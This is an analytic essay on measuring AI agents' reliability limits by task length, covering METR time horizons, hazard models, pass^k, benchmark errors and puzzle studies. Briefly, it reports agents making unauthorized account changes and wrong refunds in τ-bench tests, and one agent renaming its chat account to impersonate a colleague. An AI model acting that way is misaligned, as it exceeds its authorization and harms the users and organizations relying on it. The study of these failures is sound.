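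Real tasks are mixed in this way. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all successes or all failures. That share would be about 60% if the runs of a task were independent and its length alone set the chance of success.

### What repeated runs can add

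Zhao proved that even a perfectly measured success curve doesn't determine k, assuming that all tasks share the same k but some are more hazardous than others. For a logistic curve with steepness b, any k equal to or greater than b can produce exactly that curve, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. If b is 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2).

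The same holds for Weibull fits, so a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that had constant hazards (k = 1) but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

Running each task twice supplies some of the missing information. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 25% if it is hard, or 53% overall. Single runs of two-hour tasks also succeed 53% of the time. With constant hazards, the two figures match for any mix of tasks, because running a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as running a two-hour task of the same difficulty once.

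If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be safer than the first hour of a new one. A model would then succeed in a single two-hour run more often than in both of two separate one-hour runs, and its success rate on single runs would fall to the rate for the pair only at some length beyond two hours. If the hazard rose, the two rates would match before two hours.

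On the first suite in METR's data, Zhao found that two GPT-5 runs on a task both succeeded about as often as one run on a task 1.23 times as long. If the hazard were constant, the factor would be 2. For the five frontier models on that suite (here, models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), the factors were between 1.18 and 1.35. All five 95% intervals were below 2, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

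If this is right, each narrow kind of task has a fairly sharp length limit. In the Weibull formula, GPT-5's factor corresponds to a k of about 3.3. If the agent completed one such kind of task half the time at 60 minutes, it would succeed 80% of the time at 43 minutes and 20% at 78. The gentle slope of the overall curve would come mostly from differences between tasks. A developer who defined the kind of task narrowly could then state a much longer limit for the same success rate.

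The result depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. A server fault could make runs launched together fail together, so Zhao compared runs from batches started at least an hour apart. Anything that affected several batches would still distort the result.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. This is doubtful for a suite whose short and long tasks come from different collections, although the finding survived when Zhao used HCAST tasks alone.
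- The overall success curve must be logistic.
- A two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, the result means only that tasks become harder for the agent faster than they become longer for a person.

The evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 is weaker. Only five of its ten frontier models had enough runs in separate batches, and the results for three of those five pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results for none of the ten models clearly pointed to a rising hazard. But none of the more than 600 intervals that Zhao counted as evidence clearly pointed to a falling hazard either. The declining hazard that Hamilton and Ord described therefore has little support, and a rising one is plausible but unproven.

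### Experiments that vary the number of steps

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by inventing one simple task and making it longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

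All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers for many turns with hardly any errors, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With an entirely correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. With wrong answers in the record, the large models also became less accurate, and more errors made the decline worse. They called this effect self-conditioning. It disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering.

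Self-conditioning is different from a rising hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent that has made no mistakes so far will make one at the next step. It rises only if accuracy declines even when every earlier step was correct, and the largest models showed almost no such decline. Self-conditioning affects accuracy only after the first mistake. That is too late to change the outcome when the task is to keep a running total, but it can matter in most real work, where an agent could still find and fix the error.

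Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with a constant probability p and no error can be repaired, an agent has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add a whole list of numbers at once, large models that answered without reasoning could not reliably handle more than six numbers. GPT-5, which reasoned first, handled 2,176 at 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. These are 2025 models, so the results are useful mainly for showing how widely models can differ on such a simple task.

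*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four artificial tasks and concluded that success follows a geometric law. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failure is the same at each step. The law fitted better than a sudden threshold or a straight line in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

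The law doesn't produce the study's own projections. Mittal reports a mean r of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projections may instead be an average over easy and hard combinations, which would fall slowly because the easy ones keep the average up at long lengths, but Mittal attributes them to the mean r. A developer shouldn't use either the 0.61 or the projections to set a limit.

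In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of records, using a tool to inspect each record and find the next. In the raw results, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, the rate at 16 steps would be 0.87 squared, or 76%, and a mixture of easy and hard chains could only raise it. DeepSeek-V3's success rate also fell faster than a constant chance of failure allows, from 67% to 27%.

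These drops suggest a rising hazard, or a limit in the setup that took effect between 8 and 16 steps. The rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. One small model did better at 16 steps than at 4.

In Mittal, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which is another sign of a rising hazard. But the first error typically came about a third of the way through, so much of that decline may have followed a mistake. The decline doesn't show that an agent that had made no mistakes became more likely to fail.

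*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

### Where errors enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first mistake that led to each failure, using a language model to read and label the runs. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later.

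In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It changed the name on its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their data can't show how often an agent fails at each stage. The early mistakes they found therefore don't establish a falling hazard, in which an agent that got past the beginning would be fairly safe. A mistake can also make the run longer. Those 81 turns of waiting make the original error fall earlier as a proportion of the run, even if it came late in the useful work.

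In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response completely removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

### When dividing a long task helps

In this example, an agent completes a four-hour task half the time. A user divides the task into eight half-hour parts and gives each to a fresh agent. The table uses the Weibull formula to show the chance that all eight parts succeed. In the last column, a perfect check follows each part, and another fresh agent gets one independent attempt at any part that failed.

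| Hazard within a task | Undivided | Divided, no checks | Divided, with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 50% | 20% | 77% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 92% | Over 99% |

Without checks, the effect of dividing a task depends on whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during the task, which is disputed. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. That would be a disadvantage if the hazard fell during a task, but Zhao's results give little reason to think it does. With good checks and retries, dividing the task helps in all three cases.

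Real checks and retries are less reliable than the ones in the table. With a constant hazard, the 95% success rate falls to 84% if the check misses one error in five. It falls to 63% if the check is perfect but two thirds of the failed parts fail again on the second attempt. Repeated failure is a serious concern because runs of the same task often all end the same way.

A check works best when it uses evidence from outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a software test or a fresh look at the files. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals, some improved at first but then ran out of room for text, while others made new arithmetic errors during the recheck. Chen and colleagues also report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information. An independent judge reading the neglected evidence might have caught 74% of the failures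 that Wang and colleagues studied, but nobody reran the agents with such a judge to test this estimate.

A retry also has to remove the cause of the failure. Restarting from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. A user should therefore check the plan before the first part begins. Restarting the agent can't undo some actions, such as a payment, so those need a check beforehand.

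Finally, each part of a task has to receive everything it needs from the earlier parts. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for more turns when given only the most recent ones, because they needed only the latest total and fewer old errors remained in the history. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made success fall faster, with each doubling of the number of steps cutting the odds of success by about 50%, compared with 36% when the agent kept the full history. In a long debugging session, for instance, the reasons for rejecting earlier fixes may matter hours later.

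Dividing a task into parts that each fall within a documented limit doesn't bring the whole task within that limit. If an envelope statement lists 95% success at 30 minutes, eight 30-minute parts will all succeed only about 66% of the time, assuming each succeeds at the listed rate independently of the others. A developer who wants to claim a longer limit by dividing tasks should test the whole process, including its checks and retries.

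## Stating a limit at high reliability

A 50% time horizon is useful for comparing models, but it makes a poor operating limit because the agent fails half the time at that length. Agents can also be unreliable on much shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet it failed about one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that people can't simply delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. Some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot, so an envelope statement for that work would need to set its limit at a success rate far above 50%.

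### Extending the curve past 80%

The logistic formula gives a task length for any success rate, so extending GPT-5's curve to higher reliability is easy. The table also shows a Weibull curve, which fits METR's data about equally well. Both curves pass through GPT-5's published horizons at 50% and 80%.

| Success rate | Task length, logistic curve | Task length, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
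| 80% | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |

On the logistic curve, promising 95% reliability would limit GPT-5 to tasks of less than four minutes, and promising 99% would limit it to tasks of about half a minute. Nobody has measured the horizons in the last three rows, which are extrapolated from a fitted curve. At 99%, the choice of curve alone changes the horizon by a factor of two.

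The 90% and 95% points are especially doubtful because they fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI models, so the true points could lie almost anywhere in it. The 99% point falls where METR has almost no tasks, since its single-step tasks take at most 30 seconds and its other software tasks take at least a minute.

Extrapolation can even rank models in an implausible order. Zhao fitted logistic curves to METR's newer suite and found 50% horizons of 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Extended to 99%, the same curves give 31 seconds for Opus 4 and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, which would make the newer model less reliable on very short tasks.

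The likely cause is how the curve responds to failures on easy tasks. The fitting method penalizes a curve for each result to which it assigned a low probability. The penalty for a failure is ten times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 50%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon, and it shortens the 99% horizon even more.

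METR (2026) demonstrated this in a later note on its modeling assumptions. METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the agent succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Across the reasonable curves METR tried for this model, the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two.

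### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR doesn't report time horizons above 80% reliability, partly because a 99% horizon needs many extra short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Without that diversity, the suite could miss the kind of task that the agent fails at in actual use.

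Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 300 tasks of similar length, and the agent's true failure rate is 1%, so it should fail about three. Now suppose six of the tasks are broken, perhaps because the scoring program checks for a wrong answer. The agent fails those six as well, which brings the total to about nine failures and the measured success rate to 97%. Even a perfect agent would score only 98%. The same six tasks would have little effect on a 50% horizon, since they would lower a measured rate of 50% only to 49%.

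If every model's measured success rate levels off at 98%, no task is short enough for the curve to reach 99%. METR notes that every model would then have a 99% horizon of zero. A genuine limit on the agent's reliability would look the same in the results. An agent with a ceiling of 98.5%, for example, could not support a 99% claim at any task length. Some research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and METR tried a curve with a similar ceiling of 99.5% for AI models.

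Published tests do contain errors on this scale. The widely used benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service conversations in which an agent can look up records, change bookings and issue refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of its 50 original airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Success rates were significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

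Scoring errors can also make an agent look better than it is. If the scoring program misses half of an agent's failures, a true failure rate of 2% appears as 1%. A developer who investigates only the failures will find the tasks that are unfairly hard but not the ones that are too easy to pass. Removing only the unfairly hard tasks would raise the measured success rate, so reviewers should check a sample of the successes too.

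The trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar pace. However, a growth rate isn't enough to determine any particular model's limit.

### How many tests a claim needs

A developer can avoid extrapolating by testing the agent at the proposed limit. The arithmetic is simple if each run is an independent draw from the tasks of interest. An agent with a true success rate of p succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n. To support a success rate of p with confidence c, the developer needs enough straight successes to make p^n no larger than 1 − c:

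n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(p)

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, because an agent with a true rate of only 95% would pass them all 4.8% of the time. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 such runs, and 99.9% takes 2,995. A failure rate ten times lower takes roughly ten times as many runs to show.

A single failure ruins a test of this kind, so the developer may prefer a larger test that permits a few:

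| Failures permitted | Runs to support 95% | Runs to support 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to choose the row before testing begins. Starting with 59 runs and extending the test after each failure would give a weak agent extra chances to pass.

An agent whose true success rate is above 95% may still fail the smallest test of a 95% claim, which requires 59 straight successes. An agent with a true rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 99% has a 55% chance. In practice, a developer needs either an agent that is clearly better than the claimed rate or a test much larger than the minimum.

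Running the same task repeatedly adds little evidence, because an agent that has solved a task once will usually solve it again. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If each run of those mixed-result tasks had even odds of success, six runs of one task near the horizon would carry about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Sixty runs, six on each of ten tasks, would then count as about 14 independent runs. The correlation between runs may be weaker or stronger on short tasks, but 59 different tasks are clearly better evidence than 59 runs of a few.

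Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent tests. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and an agent that can't handle one member of a family may fail the others for the same reason. A 99% claim at a single task length requires more tasks than the whole suite contains across lengths from one second to about 30 hours.

Each new task also needs a human completion time. Timing 299 half-hour tasks would take about 600 hours of professional work at METR's usual four attempts per task. Timing the same number of eight-hour tasks would take nearly 9,600 hours, almost four times the total for METR's entire first suite. A developer could reduce this work by testing mainly near the longest permitted length, provided shorter tasks of the same kind are easier.

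### What an average success rate hides

Two agents can both succeed in 95% of runs and give their users very different experiences. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of success on every task. A user who has it prepare the same report each morning has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without a failure. The second agent always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%. If each of its users repeats a single task, most of them never see a failure, but a few see one every time.

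GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks are somewhere between these extremes, so METR describes a two-hour horizon as reflecting partly how many tasks the agent can do and partly its chance of succeeding at each.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory to separate a task's difficulty from its length. METR's method relies on human completion time alone, but Moss modeled difficulty as depending on that time plus a random amount specific to each task. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

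An 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter because success rates can't rise above 100%, so very hard tasks lower the average by more than very easy ones can raise it.

The following example has three equally common tasks of the same length. Compared with the typical task, the odds of success are ten times as high on the easy task and a tenth as high on the hard one.

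| Typical task | Easy task | Hard task | Average over the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 47% | 79% |

At 50%, the success rate on a typical task equals the average across tasks, but at 90% the two differ by 11 percentage points. Moss found that this difference changes the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. The gap was wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a randomly chosen one. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, but thought the resulting limit of about six minutes for the best models sounded short.

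That conclusion met strong objections. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve is already close to the average over tasks, because the fit includes every task at each length, easy or hard. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe the typical task, but still doubted that they represent the true average. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

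The disagreement may come from the human times. Many are estimates, and METR found that only about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Moss's model treats the times as exact, so a task with a badly underestimated time looks unusually hard. The other statistician handled estimated and measured times separately, and Moss accepted that this could explain the difference. METR's rough correction for errors in the times raises 80% horizons by about 20%, so the tenfold reduction looks too severe. The distinction between a typical task and the average over tasks is still sound, and a developer should state the average, because users don't know in advance whether their task is typical.

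Defining the kind of task more narrowly would bring the two figures closer. If the definition covered only tasks that were about equally hard for their length, the figure for the average user would match the figure for the typical user.

### Succeeding every time

Counting only the tasks that an agent completes in all of several separate runs also exposes inconsistency. τ-bench introduced a measure of this, pass^k, which is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a user who can generate several answers and recognize a correct one, but a user who relies on each answer as it comes needs pass^k.

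Wang and colleagues give the usual way to estimate pass^k. If c of n runs succeeded, divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For an agent that succeeded in five of six runs, this gives a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%, whereas the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. The formula works only if each run starts from the same conditions. If the first run cancels a booking, for example, the second run is no longer the same task.

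Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that single-attempt success is the wrong measure for deployed agents, which have to succeed consistently on tasks of varying length. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría quantified the difference in *The Reliability Gap*, an October 2026 preprint. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to find the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. Averaged over models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.33 times as long as this on METR's first suite and 2.39 times as long on the second.

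That loss would be larger if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent. An agent would then need an 84% chance of success on each run to have even odds of succeeding in all four. GPT-5's curve is at 84% for 18-minute tasks, a little over an eighth of its 50% horizon. The actual loss is smaller because the agents tend to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks.

The average may also be too pessimistic for strong models. Zhao found a factor of 1.23 for GPT-5 from two successes out of two. Under the same assumptions, four out of four would raise the factor to about 1.5 and put GPT-5's limit at roughly 90 minutes.

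None of these figures is a high-reliability limit, because an agent at the four-in-four horizon still fails at least one of four runs half the time. But pass^k would be useful in an envelope statement, where a developer could report both the success rate over all runs and the share of tasks the agent completed every time. A company planning to automate one recurring job would care more about the second number, and should test the agent on that job many times before relying on it.

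### Reliability apart from the success rate

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent copes with small changes, whether it can tell when it is wrong, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties separately, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They defined 12 measures in four groups (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

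Each agent made five attempts at each of the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. Results still varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to causes such as rounding in the hardware and changes in server load.

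**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1 because the measure is meant to be separate from ability, so it is of little use without the success rate. Scores were low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The Princeton team describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but perform them in a different order.

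**Robustness.** The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning. Most models handled the faults and format changes well. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. Robustness did not vary systematically with GAIA's three difficulty levels, so a limit on task length might not protect users from this problem. Envelope tests should therefore include instructions in users' own words.

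**Predictability.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Good discrimination could raise the reliability of the work that users accept. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, then expresses doubt about 15 of its 20 failures and 10 of its 80 successes. If a person takes over those 25 tasks, the agent is right on 70 of the other 75, or 93%. A developer could then state a longer limit for a given success rate, but the limit would apply only to results that the agent did not doubt, and the developer would have to state how often the agent expresses doubt. An agent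 that is well calibrated on average but equally confident in its successes and failures offers no such benefit.

Rabanser and colleagues measured safety by counting rule violations, such as changing an account without authorization, and weighting them by severity. Recent models broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. They kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have a reassuring average. A language model judged the violations, so some judgments may be wrong.

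The overall score, an average of the other three groups, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose much more. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behavior easier. They used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might change the results.

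These benchmarks are better suited to comparing agents than to supporting a limit. A perfect score on 26 different tasks would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 89%. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks would raise that to 98%, but those tasks vary so much in kind and difficulty that the figure wouldn't apply to any one task length.

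## Complexity and kind of work as further limits

Task length leaves out much of what makes work hard for an agent. GPT-5, for example, consistently succeeded at some two-hour tasks and consistently failed at others. To separate the two groups, an envelope statement would have to include other task properties that a developer can measure before the agent starts.

One such property is how good the result has to be. *WeirdML Time Horizons* analyzes 17 unusual machine learning problems on which a model earns a score from 0 to 100%. It treats reaching each of several scores on a problem, such as 50% or 95%, as a separate task with its own estimated human time. GPT-5's time horizon was shorter for the high scores, whereas it would have been about the same for every score if human time captured all the difficulty. A likely reason is that a high score on one problem may take a single clever idea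 and little code, while a modest score on another takes a lot of routine code. A person might spend equally long on both, but a model writes routine code very fast.

The human times are the weak part of this analysis. They are predictions from four language models, which sometimes differed more than tenfold, and the benchmark's creator gave estimates three to eight times lower for three of the problems. Those lower estimates widened the gap between high and low scores, however, so inflated times probably aren't the only reason for it.

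### The number of dependent steps

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single one. This suggests counting the steps directly. Khanal and colleagues did so in a test of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each task, they estimated how long a human would take and, separately, how many tool calls a correct solution needs.

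Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require very different numbers of tool calls from an agent. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. A person has to read every page of a set of reports, but an agent can load a whole file in one step.

The benchmark has 396 tasks, divided equally among three kinds of work and four ranges of human time. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. Besides counting complete successes, Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit. For repairing a slow database query, for instance, an agent earned 25% for finding the cause, 35% for a working fix, 20% for keeping the data intact and 20% for passing the tests. These are the average scores across all ten models with the simpler scaffold:

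| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half as tasks got longer, while document scores hardly changed. Document processing had the lowest scores of the three kinds of work on the shortest tasks and the highest on the longest. A developer who tested only short tasks and assumed that all three decline at the same rate would therefore rank their limits in the wrong order.

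Long document tasks have few steps, which could plausibly explain the flat scores. But the three kinds of work also differ in their tools and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of steps. Isolating it would require tasks of one kind that differ only in the number of steps. The averages also include some weak models. The three strongest models completed about 80% of the tasks longer than two hours.

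Khanal and colleagues' results give only mixed support to their further conclusion that success falls faster than a constant chance of failure per step would predict. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as one of up to five minutes. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so a constant chance of failure predicts that it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of the long ones. It completed only 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% of the long tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

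### A claimed collapse on puzzles

Puzzles allow an exact count of steps, but a dispute in 2025 showed how easily a test built on such a count can go wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased in small increments. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

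On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time, which the Apple researchers called a complete collapse in accuracy. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much.

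The collapse came at different numbers of moves in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that models had seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training. Whatever the cause, anyone stating a limit in moves would also have to specify the puzzle.

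A short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen. It made two main objections:

- The larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles required the model to write out more moves than its output limit allowed.
- The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a three-seat boat have no solution, so the scoring program had counted models as failing for not doing the impossible.

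The reply also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

The second objection is correct, so the larger river-crossing results don't count as evidence. The first is right only for the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, thirteen disks need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, and ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so even writing the moves twice would fit. Success at writing a program also doesn't cancel the failure to make every move correctly, because the two tasks are different.

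Part of the apparent collapse comes from plotting success against the number of disks, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right throughout the puzzle would solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. Its success rate declines steadily with the number of moves but appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against disks. This doesn't explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles got harder, so part of the original finding still holds.

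*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the output limit, but they still had trouble at around eight disks, so the claimed limit on that puzzle was mostly real. On river-crossing puzzles that have solutions, the same models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, which showed that the limit claimed there had come from a faulty test.

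The limit on the Tower of Hanoi later proved to depend on the scaffold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model released before the Apple study. Their scaffold gave each call to the model the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and asked for one move. It collected several answers for each step and accepted a move only when it led the alternatives by enough votes. This works for a puzzle that divides into identical small steps with a known strategy, but most office work can't be divided that way. Still, an envelope statement for the model without the scaffold would have put the limit at a few hundred moves.

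### State and cost

The million-move scaffold succeeded partly because the model had nothing to remember. In most tasks the agent has to carry forward information, called state, such as which fixes it has tried or which of two files is current. Researchers can measure state in an artificial task by keeping the number of steps fixed and counting the items the agent has to track. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task had only one such item, and models that could look up and add numbers almost perfectly still lost track of it.

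Realistic work has no equally clear unit of state. A developer could count the earlier results that later steps rely on, but two people might well count differently. Much of the state may also be in files that the agent can reread, which should be easier than remembering it.

Khanal and colleagues tested whether taking notes would help an agent. Their second scaffold gave the agent a notepad and showed it the notes on every turn. For all ten models, the notepad either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or made no difference. In a smaller trial beforehand, it had lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.13 points and raised the weaker Mistral Nemo's by 0.05. The notes took extra tool calls and added to the text the model had to read. A better notepad might work, but a developer can't assume that adding one will keep an agent reliable on longer tasks.

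The tokens or money a model uses are much easier to measure, and a tight limit on either can make a model look less able than it is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a test that limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemma models almost always finished within the limit. Most responses from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached it mid-reasoning, so the researchers retested that model on a smaller test set with a limit four times as high.

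Budgets can also distort a comparison between short and long tasks. In the trial run for the 396-task benchmark, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. In the full study, a run cost about half a cent on average, so its results are little evidence of what an agent can do with $20.

### Messiness and feedback

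METR's tasks are self-contained, have complete instructions and can be scored by a program. To see what happens as tasks get messier, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in their first suite on 16 yes-or-no questions and added up the answers to give each task a messiness score. The questions include whether the task comes from real life, whether the agent could make a mistake it can't undo, whether the environment changes while it works, whether it has to seek out information it wasn't given, and whether it lacks a way to check its own work.

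The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score an estimated 9 to 15, so the suite contains nothing as messy as some fairly ordinary professional work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict. Success rates improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, though from a lower level.

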